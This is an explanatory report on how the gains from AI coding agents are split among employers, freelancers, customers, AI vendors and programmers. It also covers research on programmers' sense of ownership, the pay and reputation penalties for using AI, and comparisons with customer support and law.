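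Suppose a firm with 100 employees takes in $30 million a year, or $300,000 per employee. It dismisses ten developers and pays the $1.5 million it saves to an AI vendor for agents that do their work. Revenue per employee rises to about $333,000, but profit stays the same.

Profit margins would be better evidence, but a higher margin in 2025 could come from earlier cuts in hiring rather than from coding agents. Many software companies slowed their hiring sharply in 2022, before coding agents existed, and a company that stops hiring usually becomes more profitable for a while. Separating the two effects would require comparing firms that adopted agents at different times, as Chen and Stratton did for output.

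### Whether agencies and freelancers pass on their savings

Agencies and freelancers who quote a fixed price can choose how much of their savings to pass on, unlike those who bill by the hour. If a contractor lowers the price of the export feature from $2,400 to $1,345, the client gets half of the $2,110 saving and the contractor keeps the rest.

Revenue at the freelance marketplace Fiverr fell by 15.5% over the year to its latest quarter, and active buyers by 21.9%. Malo and colleagues note that its management partly blamed AI for reducing demand for the work that is easiest to automate. At its rival Upwork, clients spent 3.6% less but the company's adjusted profit rose by 12.3%, so a platform can evidently become more profitable while its freelancers earn less in total.

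These figures can't show how much of the saving clients received. A 15% fall in revenue could mean that freelancers did the same jobs for 15% less, or that they lost 15% of their jobs and charged the old price for the rest. Clients paid less for the same work only in the first case. In the second, some may have done the work themselves with AI and others may have abandoned it. Both marketplaces also sell design, writing and many other services.

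The national accounts also don't show whether agencies pass on their savings. Software that outside firms write to order fell from 39.7% of US software investment in 2022 to 37.1% in 2025, with the rest going to packaged software and software that companies write for themselves. The fall could reflect lower prices, fewer projects or faster growth in packaged software. To answer the question, researchers would need agencies' quotes for comparable projects before and after they adopted agents.

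### The cost of building instead of buying

Customers who can build the software they need don't have to wait for a firm to lower its prices. Malo and colleagues compare buying with building for one customer and one workflow. For example, a team that uses a professional image editor only to crop pictures and remove backgrounds needs a tool that does just those two things.

They define the cost of buying over a given number of months as

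buying = subscription + integration + administration + lock-in

Integration means connecting the product to the customer's other systems. Administration covers work such as managing accounts and renewals. Lock-in is the cost of depending on a vendor that is hard to leave and may therefore raise its price.

Building involves different costs:

building = coding + verification + migration + hosting + maintenance + expected failures

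Verification means checking that the tool works, and migration means moving data and users over to it. The AI fees for writing and testing the tool count as coding and verification costs. Hosting includes AI fees only if the finished tool uses a model, which many tools written by agents don't. The cost of expected failures is the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it would cause, so a 5% chance of a $400,000 error adds $20,000 to the total.

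Malo and colleagues also allow for factors that are hard to price, such as convenience, control and trust, which can favour either building or buying. They use the term "software substitution frontier" for the set of workflows that a customer could build for less than the cost of buying. Better agents expand that set if they reduce coding costs by more than they raise other costs. Whether agents also make verification and maintenance cheaper is an open question. Malo and colleagues haven't estimated any of these costs, but their equations show what a proper test would have to measure.

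### A 36-month example

Suppose a company pays $30 a month for each of 200 employees to use a project-planning program, and is considering replacing it with its own. The figures below are invented, and they assume that integration, administration, lock-in and migration make no difference overall.

| Cost over 36 months | Buy | Build with an agent | Build if coding were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $216,000 | – | – |
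| Coding | – | $40,000 | $0 |
| Checking | – | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Upkeep | – | $108,000 | $108,000 |
| Expected failures | – | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $216,000 | $198,000 | $158,000 |

Building saves the company $18,000, or about 8%. If coding were free, the company would save only another $40,000, because writing the first version accounts for a fifth of the cost of building.

Small changes in upkeep or team size could make buying cheaper than building. Upkeep costs $3,000 a month, for 50 hours of work at $60 an hour. If the tool needed 59 hours a month, buying would be cheaper. Buying would also be cheaper for a company with fewer than 184 users, unless a smaller team could manage with a simpler tool. Building also takes two and a half years to break even, because the company commits $90,000 to coding, checking and expected failures, then saves $3,000 a month in subscription fees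 after paying for upkeep.

However, the customer can gain without building anything. If the vendor believes the customer could build its own tool for $198,000, the vendor has a reason to offer a price just under $27.50 per user. If coding were free, the price would have to go below $22. Malo and colleagues point out that this pressure could affect prices before vendors lose any sales. A count of cancelled subscriptions would not show this effect.

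Vendors have an advantage in this negotiation because they spread their costs across many customers. If 100 companies use the same program, $3,000 of monthly upkeep costs each of them $30. The vendor's developers can also save money by using agents, but this helps the customer only if the vendor passes the savings on, which it has more reason to do when the customer could leave.

If the company builds the tool, $138,000 of the $198,000 goes to checking and upkeep, probably mostly for people's time. The money it used to pay the vendor would mostly go to its own technical staff, with some going to a hosting company and an AI vendor. Cheaper coding can therefore move programming jobs from software firms to their customers.

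### What customers have done so far

Some customers say they have already chosen to build software instead of buying it. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 with 1,719 responses from 97 countries. In the survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had passed up at least one purchase of a program or feature because it could use coding agents to build its own. The question counts a small add-on the same as a company-wide accounting system, so the 32% does not show how much money software firms lost. It also does not show whether the replacements worked.

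Replacing a vendor is still an unusual reason to build software in-house. In a 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 77.3% of 13,338 developers who build software for their own organisations said they write small scripts, 63.0% said they make internal tools for their team, and only 18.6% said they were replacing paid vendors. Many of those scripts probably do jobs that nobody would have bought a product for, in which case the customer gains and no software firm loses.

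National spending shows no shift towards building either. The share of US software investment that companies spent on writing their own software fell from 14.0% in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025. But government statisticians value this software by what companies pay the developers who write it, so the figure wouldn't change if the same developers built twice as many tools for the same salaries. The data also end in 2025, the first year many companies had agents.

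Free alternatives have had mixed success. Malo and colleagues compared installations through Homebrew, which many Mac users use to install software. AppFlowy, a free alternative to the note-taking program Notion, had only 2.4% as many installations as Notion. Bruno, a free alternative to Postman, a popular program for testing connections between software systems, had 54% as many as Postman. But Bruno is older than ChatGPT, and Postman's installations more than doubled between 2019 and 2026.

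The product team at Lucid, a software firm, looked at commercial products and then built its own tool, Archie, to research customer accounts. The team reports that it then had to deal with usage fees, code review, security work and uncertainty about maintenance, all of which would remain even if coding were free. AI agents can already produce much of a first version. Selected recent models averaged between 86% and 92% on a test that asks them to build web applications from short descriptions. The test checks how an application behaves when someone clicks through it, but not its security or continued operation.

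Customers' early gains seem to come mainly from small tools they couldn't previously justify. Narrow products, such as screen recorders and PDF converters, are probably the most exposed to competition from their own customers. Large systems that handle regulated data or connect many departments should be safer, because coding is a smaller part of their cost.

### Where an AI vendor's revenue goes

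An AI vendor is likely to be paid whether customers build software or buy it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing that companies must make before selling shares to the public in the United States, is dated October 26. An amendment a week later added third-quarter results. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion that quarter, up from the first-quarter figure of $4.7 billion reported by Williams (2026) in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*.

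*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives total expenses for the second and third quarters. Second-quarter computing costs come from Tully, and third-quarter computing costs come from Sacra, which researches private companies. The table uses these figures to show where each $100 of revenue went.

| For each $100 of revenue | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
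|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | $48 | $58 |
| Other expenses | $44 | $45 |
| Operating profit or loss | $8 | −$3 |

Computing became more expensive for Anthropic because it rented $5.0 billion worth at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. Matching employees' donations to charity added another $2.0 billion of expenses. Excluding the matching donations and the shares it gives employees, its adjusted operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. This figure overstates profitability for shareholders, because paying staff in shares reduces existing owners' stakes. Paying staff this way also means that some of the money from AI tools goes to the vendor's own employees.

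At the second-quarter average, about $410 of the $856 that the company spent per developer in April would have gone on computing. This is only a rough estimate, because the average covers all Anthropic products and includes the cost of developing new models.

The accounts do not show how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* quotes an analyst who calls Claude Code the biggest driver of growth and says its annualized revenue passed $2.5 billion in February. That was about 13% of Anthropic's annualized first-quarter revenue. The share from all coding is presumably higher, since other companies also pay to use Claude in their own programming tools.

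It is also unclear how much Anthropic earns on each task after paying to run the model. PitchBook (2026) estimated its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, at about 44% in the second quarter. That seems low, because it implies direct costs of $56 for every $100 of revenue, when the whole computing bill, including research, was $48. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* uses a much higher figure, which can be right only if it excludes most of the computing bill. If serving customers is that cheap, Anthropic has plenty of room to cut prices, but it still has to pay for new models.

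Other technology companies receive much of this money. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion in future computing payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models. OpenAI's accounts for 2025, which a journalist made public, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) calculates that close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, so OpenAI seems to have paid Microsoft more than its own customers paid OpenAI. The computing suppliers must pay for chips, buildings and electricity, so their profit is smaller than these sums.

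### Price cuts, usage limits and free models

Competition has started to limit what vendors can charge. Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, and would have grown by $6.0 billion without price cuts on new models and contractual discounts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the quarter's slower growth partly to stronger competition from OpenAI and to users' dislike of several Claude models. Williams raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation.

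New models can also do the same work with less computing. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. The same cut would lower the agent's fee for the export feature from $50 to $30. Anthropic would then need customers to run two-thirds more tasks to earn the same revenue.

So far, customers have increased their use by far more than that. Malo and colleagues report that the lowest cost of solving at least 60% of the problems on one coding test fell from $186.50 in December 2024 to $4.80 by August 2025. Yet the company that was doubling its pull requests increased its monthly spending per developer about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026. Developers gave agents more work and could move to newer, more expensive models instead of paying less for the old ones.

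Vendors can also raise prices without changing the price list. Suppose a $200 monthly plan covers 100 typical tasks, and the vendor lowers the limit to 80. Each task now costs $2.50 instead of $2, a 25% increase. Anthropic lists changing usage limits among the risks in its filing. A company that has reorganised its work around one vendor's agent may have to accept the new limit until it can move its workflows elsewhere.

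Open-weight models limit this power. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run it on their own or rented computers. If an open-weight model can do the job, an employer needs to pay little more than the cost of running it. PitchBook argues that these models are narrowing the gap with closed models on tests but don't replace the integration and support that large companies buy from vendors. If so, they should hold down the price of routine coding more than the price of difficult work on a bank's main systems.

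Anthropic's spending commitments could push its prices up or down. It has agreed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, including $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027. A full year of revenue at the third-quarter pace would be about $67.8 billion, slightly less than the $69.8 billion. Anthropic has ample cash to cover a gap for a while, but it will eventually need more revenue, which is a reason to raise prices or tighten limits.

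Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If demand slowed, Anthropic would still have to pay for computers that nobody was using. It would then gain from selling time on them at almost any price above electricity and other running costs. At such prices, employers would keep more of the saving and Anthropic's investors would bear the loss.

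### The gain to people who use software

Software users might be gaining more than any of these companies. Economists measure this gain as consumer surplus, the difference between the most that people would pay for something and what they actually pay. Users' surplus from software doesn't appear in any company's accounts. When a better program helps an employee finish a report sooner, for example, no one bills for the time saved.

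Private tools are especially hard to value. When a department builds a tool and drops a $10,000 subscription, national statistics may record less spending on software even if the department is better off. Malo and colleagues suggest following individual customers from their first attempt to build a tool through checking, maintenance and later purchases. That would show how much they stop spending and whether they keep using what they built. Valuing the better software would require more data, such as how long people's work takes before and after a change, or what payment they would accept to go back to the old version.

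Even that wouldn't show how much of the gain came from AI. Suppose the invoicing company adds a feature that matches bank payments to invoices and saves each of 1,000 customers one hour a month, worth $30, for a total of $30,000 a month. If the company would have written the feature by hand and released it a week later, AI contributed one week of that gain, or about $6,900. If the company would never have built it without an agent, AI contributed the full $30,000 every month. Choosing between these estimates requires knowing what the company would have done without the agent, and even its managers may not know.

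## Whether programmers feel the work is theirs, and how others credit it

Company accounts don't record the hours that software saves its users or what a programmer loses by enjoying the job less on the same salary. Programmers who say AI has made their work worth less can mean at least four things.

| Complaint | What the programmer has lost | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| I am paid less | Income, compared with what the job would pay without AI | Salaries and job offers |
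| I am replaceable | Security and bargaining power | Fewer openings and outside offers |
| I get less credit | The good opinion of clients, managers or colleagues | Lower ratings for the same work once people know AI helped |
| The work means less to me | The feeling of having made something | Programmers' own reports |

Someone can have good grounds for one of these complaints and none for the others. A contractor who quotes a fixed $2,400 for the export feature may earn more per hour than ever but lose the client's respect for having an agent write it, if the client finds out. A senior engineer the company can't do without may be well paid and widely admired and still miss writing code.

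Pay and hiring records cover the complaints about money and replaceability fairly well. Pay has barely changed for programmers who stay in their jobs, while juniors face fewer openings and weaker offers. Those records don't measure credit or meaning, so the evidence on them comes from experiments and surveys.

### Where the feeling of ownership comes from

People who feel psychological ownership of something experience it as an extension of themselves, as Bergh and Vassar (2026) explain in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*. The management researchers Jon Pierce, Tatiana Kostova and Kurt Dirks traced the feeling to controlling the thing, knowing it closely and investing oneself in it. None of these requires legal ownership, so a salaried developer has always been able to feel that a billing system was theirs even though the company owned the code.

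A coding agent reduces the developer's control over details. A developer who writes the export feature by hand decides what each function does and how to handle an invoice with no date. With an agent, the developer still has real control over what to ask for and whether to accept the result, but the agent makes most of the smaller choices. If the agent works alone, the developer may make no choices between assigning the issue and reviewing the finished code.

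Writing code by hand also forces the developer to understand it, at least at the time. When an agent writes the code, understanding it is extra work that the developer can skip. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, cites computer scientist Peter Naur's view of programming as theory building, which emphasises the programmer's understanding. On that view, a developer who accepts working code without studying it has skipped the main part of the job.

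The most obvious change is the drop in effort from 40 hours to four. Supervising agents can still be exhausting, but it isn't clear that checking a program makes people as attached to it as writing it does.

Programmers might still feel that they own the product, if not the code. Senior engineers have long left much of the coding to juniors without feeling that the system belonged to someone else. *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) reports that people who built software by directing AI attributed ownership to whoever set the goal and guided the work, not to whoever carried it out. That gives people who don't set the goals little reason to feel ownership. The junior engineer who felt like a proxy for Claude Code was passing on a manager's ideas for the agent to code.

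### Less possession, much the same responsibility

In *Whose Code Is It?* (2026), Seo, Deldari and Mentis studied how feelings of ownership change as AI does more of the programming. According to Camargo, as AI contributed more, the 30 participants felt the code was less their own and attributed more of it to the AI. Their willingness to accept accountability for software in use changed much less.

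Customers are reassured that someone still accepts responsibility, but this arrangement may be bad for programmers. Camargo imagines a developer who skims a change written by AI and approves it without noticing that it divides by zero. The program fails and a student can't enrol in a course. The model produced the faulty line, but this doesn't determine who should have caught it or who must now fix it. Camargo also mentions the "moral crumple zone", researcher M. C. Elish's term for the risk that people blame whoever was nearest to a failure, even if that person had little control over it. A developer with 44 pull requests to submit each month could easily be blamed in this way.

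Programmers can accept responsibility for their code and still assign some of it to the AI. *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant* (2024) asked a corporation's employees who was responsible for keeping copyrighted material out of their code. About 89% said they were, and 96% said the AI assistant was.

### Students who used a chatbot

Bergh and Vassar gave 55 computer science students three short programming problems and up to 30 minutes to solve them. One group could use ChatGPT, and the other could search the web with Google's AI features turned off. Afterwards, students estimated what percentage of the submitted answers was their own.

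| Average result | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the answers they called their own | 44.6% | 80.8% |
| Psychological ownership, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Score on the programming problems | 89% | 69% |
| Score on a memory quiz immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Time spent | 16 minutes | 24 minutes |

The students with ChatGPT produced better programs but felt less ownership of them. They also spent less time on the work and remembered less of it, which fits the idea that ownership depends partly on knowledge and effort. Of the students without AI, 85% accurately recalled a line they had just submitted, compared with 48% of those with ChatGPT. But the experiment can't show whether students felt less ownership because they spent less time, knew the code less well or had watched ChatGPT write it.

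The 44.6% average covers students who used ChatGPT in two very different ways. Of the 29 students, 15 pasted in the instructions or starting code and accepted its solution, while 14 wrote code themselves and used it only to check or debug. If those 14 had felt as much ownership as the students without AI, the average would be 44.6% only if the other 15 called about 11% of their answers their own. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that how people use AI may affect their sense of ownership as much as whether they use it.

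### Students whose agents wrote nearly everything

The students in Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro's *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) handed far more of the work to AI. In a university course, 18 pairs had one week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with coding agents. They were supposed to follow "spec-driven development", in which a specification sets out what each part must do before the agent writes any code. In principle, the specification is the part that belongs to the human.

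The specifications were meant to keep the students in control, but agents wrote at least 69% of them, sometimes after a prompt of a few words. Students recorded only 1% as handwritten, and the origin of the rest is unknown.

The 33 students who answered a survey typically credited themselves with half of the ideas and a fifth of the code. Only 27% agreed that the code was truly theirs, but 52% would put the project in their portfolio. One student compared their own role to an engineer's and the AI's to a bricklayer's. That student's team had also generated 57,000 lines of filler that its game never used, to reach the size target.

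Of the 33 students, 17 (52%) felt responsible for defects in the code, but six of those 17 couldn't modify it without the agent. Across the whole group, 55% couldn't modify the code without the agent, and 58% disagreed that they could explain any part of it to a colleague.

Students who read more of the agent's code felt more ownership of it (a correlation of 0.43), but the typical student read only 30% of the code before adding it to the project. Reading may make people feel that code is theirs, or people who already care about a project may read more of it. Students' confidence in their own programming correlated more strongly with ownership (0.57).

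Students' sense of ownership didn't detectably vary with the share of their team's commits that came from agents, perhaps because almost every team delegated most of the coding. In the 14 pairs that Pinto and colleagues could compare, the partner who submitted more commits usually felt more ownership, but didn't report knowing the code any better. Apparently, people who direct an agent can feel some attachment to the result without understanding it well. With so few students and so many comparisons, though, these patterns are only suggestive.

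### What students can't show about working programmers

Neither student study lasted long enough to show whether programmers feel more ownership of code as they get to know it through maintenance. A student is done with an assignment after handing it in, while an employee may maintain the same program for ten years. A developer who accepts an AI-written export feature in March without reading it, then repairs it in June, August and November, will probably know it well by the end of the year.

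Experienced programmers may also react differently from people who are still learning. They are better able to judge an agent's code, which could help them feel in control of it. But they have also spent years acquiring a skill that an agent now supplies cheaply, and they may grieve for that craft in a way that first-year students, who never had it, can't.

The assignments were unusual too. Almost no employer would ask two people for 100,000 lines in a week, and several students blamed that target for their not reviewing the code. The other experiment used introductory problems and a chatbot, not an agent working on a large program. The two studies make it plausible that agents weaken programmers' sense of ownership, but they can't show how many professionals feel this way or how much it bothers them.

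People may find a task less meaningful simply because they know AI did the creative part. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes experiments by Nikolova and colleagues (2026) in which people in the Netherlands and the United States worked with advertising slogans. Those who believed that AI had done the creative work found the task less meaningful and put in less effort. The effects seem to have been small, but a developer who works with an agent is reminded all day that AI is doing creative work.

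### Lower pay for the same work

People sometimes publicly claim work that they don't feel is theirs. Camargo cites an experiment by Draxler and colleagues in which people felt little ownership of AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors. One reason to do so is that people can face negative consequences for admitting they used AI.

In *The AI Penalty*, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2026) report 13 studies with 4,956 participants, who consistently chose to pay workers less if the workers had used AI. This held across different tasks, types of worker and forms of payment, and it also held when participants set real payments for gig workers.

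The penalty remained even when the quality of the output was the same, which suggests that it doesn't come only from people expecting AI-assisted work to be worse.

Kim and colleagues attribute the penalty to perceived effort, which is how hard the worker seems to have tried, and perceived agency, which is how much of the main intellectual or creative contribution seems to come from the worker. A client who learns that an agent wrote the export feature may conclude that the contractor barely worked or didn't make the important decisions.

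If people judge agency as well as effort, a programmer can save time and still deserve full pay by making the central decisions. If they judged effort alone, any tool that saved time would make the programmer seem to deserve less. Kim and colleagues found that workers who kept creative control of the core task recovered most of the lost pay. A contractor who designs the export feature and delegates the routine code can therefore expect to be paid more than one who also delegates the design, even if both deliver the same program.

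If the feature now takes an afternoon, a client can reasonably expect to share the saving by paying less, and competition may eventually force the contractor to lower the price anyway. But that argument is about cost and should apply to any method that saves as much time. A client who objects specifically to AI is judging what the contractor deserves.

Even a large penalty might not stop a contractor from using an agent. If the client cut the $2,400 fee by a quarter, the contractor would still keep $1,750 after paying for the agent, or about $437 an hour. The client would have to cut the fee by 88% to bring the contractor back to the old $60 an hour. The penalty gives contractors a much stronger reason to hide their use of an agent than to stop.

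Salaried programmers have some protection from the judgement that AI users deserve less, because an employer can't usually recalculate their pay after each task. Kim and colleagues found a smaller penalty when the employment contract ruled out a pay cut, and Danish pay records showed no detectable effect of chatbot use on earnings. That judgement may therefore affect bonuses, freelance fees and promotions long before it affects salaries, if it ever does.

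### What colleagues and managers think of AI users

Using AI can damage a worker's reputation even when pay isn't at stake. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes four experiments by Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll with more than 4,400 participants. In one, 497 people imagined using either AI or an ordinary software tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to disclose using it.

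Their fears were largely justified. Another 1,215 people read descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent. The employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference. Reif finds it ironic that some people who use AI because they are motivated to get more done are then judged less motivated.

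Reif and her colleagues also asked 1,718 people to act as hiring managers, with pay that depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while managers who frequently used it preferred candidates who used it every day. A programmer's reputation may therefore depend on how much their boss uses AI as well as on the quality of the work.

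These were first impressions of strangers, formed by people recruited online. A manager who has worked with a good developer for years probably won't decide that the developer is lazy for using a new tool. Contractors with new clients and junior developers in job interviews don't have that history to protect them.

Other experiments suggest that people act on these judgements. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants gave up some of their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had used a language model for a task. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* finds that employees stigmatise colleagues who depend on AI, and give them less help. This could matter in software, where a developer often needs a colleague to review a change before it goes into use.

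Workers in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) relied less on AI because they expected a manager to score them lower for using it. When the same workers ranked other people, they also marked them down for relying on AI. They earned more if they accurately predicted who would do well in a later job, so the lower rankings may have been partly a sensible guess about skill rather than prejudice.

### Whether the penalty lasts once everyone uses AI

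Software is one of the fields where the penalty for using AI is most likely to disappear. In the last experiment by Reif and her colleagues, it disappeared when the task was digital and clearly suited to AI, and participants thought AI users were slightly better suited to the work. Frequent AI users were also less likely to see other users as lazy. Programming is that kind of task, and most developers already use coding agents every week.

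Some employers already reward AI use, which participants in these experiments punished. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) describes technology companies that use internal leaderboards to track and reward the employees who consume the most AI tokens. *Many developers are using AI just to show off to their boss* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most developers in one survey feared losing their jobs if they didn't use AI. At these companies, a developer who writes everything by hand is more likely to have to justify that choice than one who uses AI.

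But familiarity with AI doesn't always make people judge its use less harshly. Across 16 experiments with 27,491 people, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) finds that readers rate creative writing lower when they believe AI was involved, and that attempts to reduce this penalty mostly failed. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictitious doctors. Younger people penalised doctors more than older people did for using AI, so a generation that grows up with AI won't necessarily be more forgiving.

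Readers rated AI-assisted writing lower partly because it seemed less authentic. Programmers are in a better position than novelists, because few people care whether a software feature such as an export button is authentic. The penalty for using AI may last longer among clients who don't use it themselves, and where code serves as proof of personal skill, as it does for an open-source volunteer or a junior programmer with a portfolio.

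Even if people stop singling out AI users, the whole profession could get less credit. A manager can compare the effort of one developer who uses an agent with that of nine who don't. If all ten use agents, the manager can no longer make that comparison, but may decide that programming is easy and that none of them deserves much of a raise. An experiment that compares AI users with non-users would miss this change.

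IT workers interviewed for *AI in the Workplace* (2026) disagreed about how AI would affect their pay. One expected AI use to become normal and make no difference to pay. Another thought that a company paying for both an AI and a person would try to spend less on the person. Two wondered whether lower pay might be fair if they worked fewer hours.

### What programmers say about their work

Many programmers are unhappy in 2026, though not necessarily because of AI. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 22% of 18,876 respondents said they were happy at work, 33% unhappy and 45% complacent. Respondents were less happy than the year before. Stack Overflow links this to rapid innovation and an uncertain job market, but the figures don't separate developers who are worried about redundancy from those who are bored by reviewing an agent's code.

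Cawley's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* (2026) also reports growing distrust of how AI may affect developers' jobs. Junior developers seem particularly worried. Hale's *AI is changing what it means to be a software developer* (2026) describes a study in which they feared for their long-term careers. That fear is consistent with the fall in junior hiring. It is mainly about being replaceable, so a junior developer who enjoys working with an agent could still have good reason to feel it.

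Most programmers don't think their skills have become worthless. In a survey of European IT professionals by the job site DevITJobs, which received 15,729 responses, 82% said that learning to code is still worthwhile (Salivio, 2026, *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills*). Many were speaking from experience with AI, since 59% reported using it extensively at work. But people who have already learned to code have a reason to want to believe it was worthwhile. Coding could also be worth learning even if it pays less than it used to.

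InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by Atlassian, which sells project management software. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, and only 28% reported noticeably less friction in their work than before AI.

The tools probably didn't get worse over that year. Developers may have started to count the time they spend correcting AI output, or may be so used to the faster pace that they no longer think of it as time saved. Different people may also have answered in the two years. Since developers have misjudged their own speed before, the fall is better evidence of changing attitudes than of changing productivity.

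Still, 26% of developers said they saved at least ten hours, a quarter of a normal working week. Other workers have reported greater job satisfaction when AI saves them time. Someone who disliked writing spreadsheet exports may be delighted to stop, and may find more meaning in the work that remains, but the same agent could take away a colleague's favourite part of the job.

Hale's *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI* (2026) reports on a survey in which some developers said they would rather have unlimited access to AI than a 10% raise in 2027. How much weight the result deserves depends on who paid for the survey and who answered it. A company that sells AI tools would welcome this finding, and developers who already depend on those tools are the most likely to choose unlimited access.

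The preference is plausible, though. Heavy users often reach their usage limits, according to The Pixel Pioneers' *The impact of AI on software engineers in 2026*, so unlimited access would spare them interruptions. The technical workers in METR's survey typically valued keeping their AI tools even more highly, but they were comparing having AI with having none. Most developers already have some access, so removing the limits should be worth less to them.

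A developer who turns down a raise for AI access probably isn't complaining mainly about pay. Some may enjoy the work more with an agent, while others may fear falling behind colleagues who have one. Either way, the employer could benefit. A 10% raise for a developer on $150,000 would cost $15,000 a year. The company that set out to double its pull requests was spending about $10,300 a year per developer on Claude Code. At that level of use, an employer that had spent nothing on AI could save about $4,700 a year by granting access instead of the raise, and own everything the developer made with it.

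## Other professions compared with software

A salaried developer has no automatic claim on the revenue from their code, whereas a partner in a law firm shares the firm's profits and a self-published novelist earns money from each sale. If AI let all three work twice as fast, some of their incomes could rise while others fell.

Software also suits AI unusually well. Demirer and colleagues attribute the early arrival of coding tools to the structure of code and the large supply of training data, and they warn that their estimates may not apply to other fields. A coding agent can run its own code and fix the errors. Nobody needs a licence to write programs, and a finished program costs almost nothing to copy. The table compares software with four other kinds of work.

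| Work | Can a computer check it? | Licence needed? | Usual pay | Material to train AI on | Cheap to copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Often, by running tests | No | Salary | Plenty of public code | Yes |
| Customer support | Partly, from records of solved problems | No | Wage and bonuses | Mostly private chats | No |
| Law | Rarely | Yes | Profits for partners, salaries for juniors | Public judgments, confidential advice | Rarely |
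| Self-published novels | No | No | A share of sales | Plenty, mostly under copyright | Yes |
| Breast-cancer screening in Sweden | Only later, after further tests | Yes | Salary | Private medical records | No |

### Customer support and the methods of the best workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions from small businesses by online chat. Most of them worked in the Philippines, for a large business-software company or its subcontractors. From late 2020, the company gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which suggested replies they could use, edit or ignore. The company could train only a few people at a time, so the researchers could compare workers who had the assistant with those still waiting for it.

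With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems an hour, or about 2.3 instead of 2.0. The least skilled and least experienced workers improved by about 30%. The most skilled got a little faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

Novices caught up partly because the assistant passed on the methods of the best workers. Its developer trained it on past chats, labelled with results such as whether the worker had solved the problem, and gave top performers' chats extra weight. Top performers tend to ask more questions before suggesting a fix, so they waste less time on the wrong problem. A novice whose customer couldn't log in could now see the question an expert would have asked. Less skilled workers began to write more like skilled ones. People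 who had used the assistant also seem to have learned from it, because they still worked faster than before when the assistant was down.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, so they can't say for certain whether the top performers were compensated for supplying training examples. The pay system they describe gave these workers no reason to expect it. Workers earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for targets such as the number of chats per hour, and managers estimated that bonuses made up 20–40% of take-home pay. None of the targets mentioned was for good training examples, which AI companies have since paid other experts to produce.

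Novices could earn bigger bonuses, though perhaps only temporarily. Managers told the researchers that companies commonly raise targets when too many people reach them. Suppose the bonus starts at two resolved problems an hour. A novice who improves from 1.6 to 2.1 earns it. If the company then raises the target to 2.2, the novice loses the bonus but still solves about 30% more problems an hour than before.

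The job did become more pleasant. Customers were politer and asked to speak to a manager almost 25% less often. Newer workers also seemed less likely to quit, although the company may have given the assistant to people it expected to stay.

In customer support, more of the productivity gain reached customers than in software, where a 180% increase in commits came with only 30% more releases. When a support worker resolves a problem, the customer benefits without waiting for a review or release. But a support conversation can't be sold to many customers the way software can. The researchers estimate that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours, so it would need fewer people unless better service led customers to ask for more help.

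A later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), also found shorter chats and higher customer ratings, but no detectable fall in how often customers had to try again. It found signs that AI disrupted how top performers worked. At both companies, top performers seem to have gained the least from using AI, even though an AI system could learn the most from them.

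### Lawyers who charge by the hour

A law firm that bills $600 an hour charges $6,000 for a brief that takes ten hours. If AI cuts the work to five hours, the firm has to charge $1,200 an hour to earn the same amount. A firm that had quoted a fixed $6,000 would keep the whole saving, at least until the client negotiated a lower price. Any gain or loss goes first to the partners who own the firm. Associates, who are salaried junior lawyers, share in a gain only if the partners raise their pay.

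American law firms still bill mostly by the hour. According to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026), 90% of legal spending is billed at standard hourly rates. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers, so it has an interest in telling firms that they need to change, but its financial figures come from the reported results of 184 firms.

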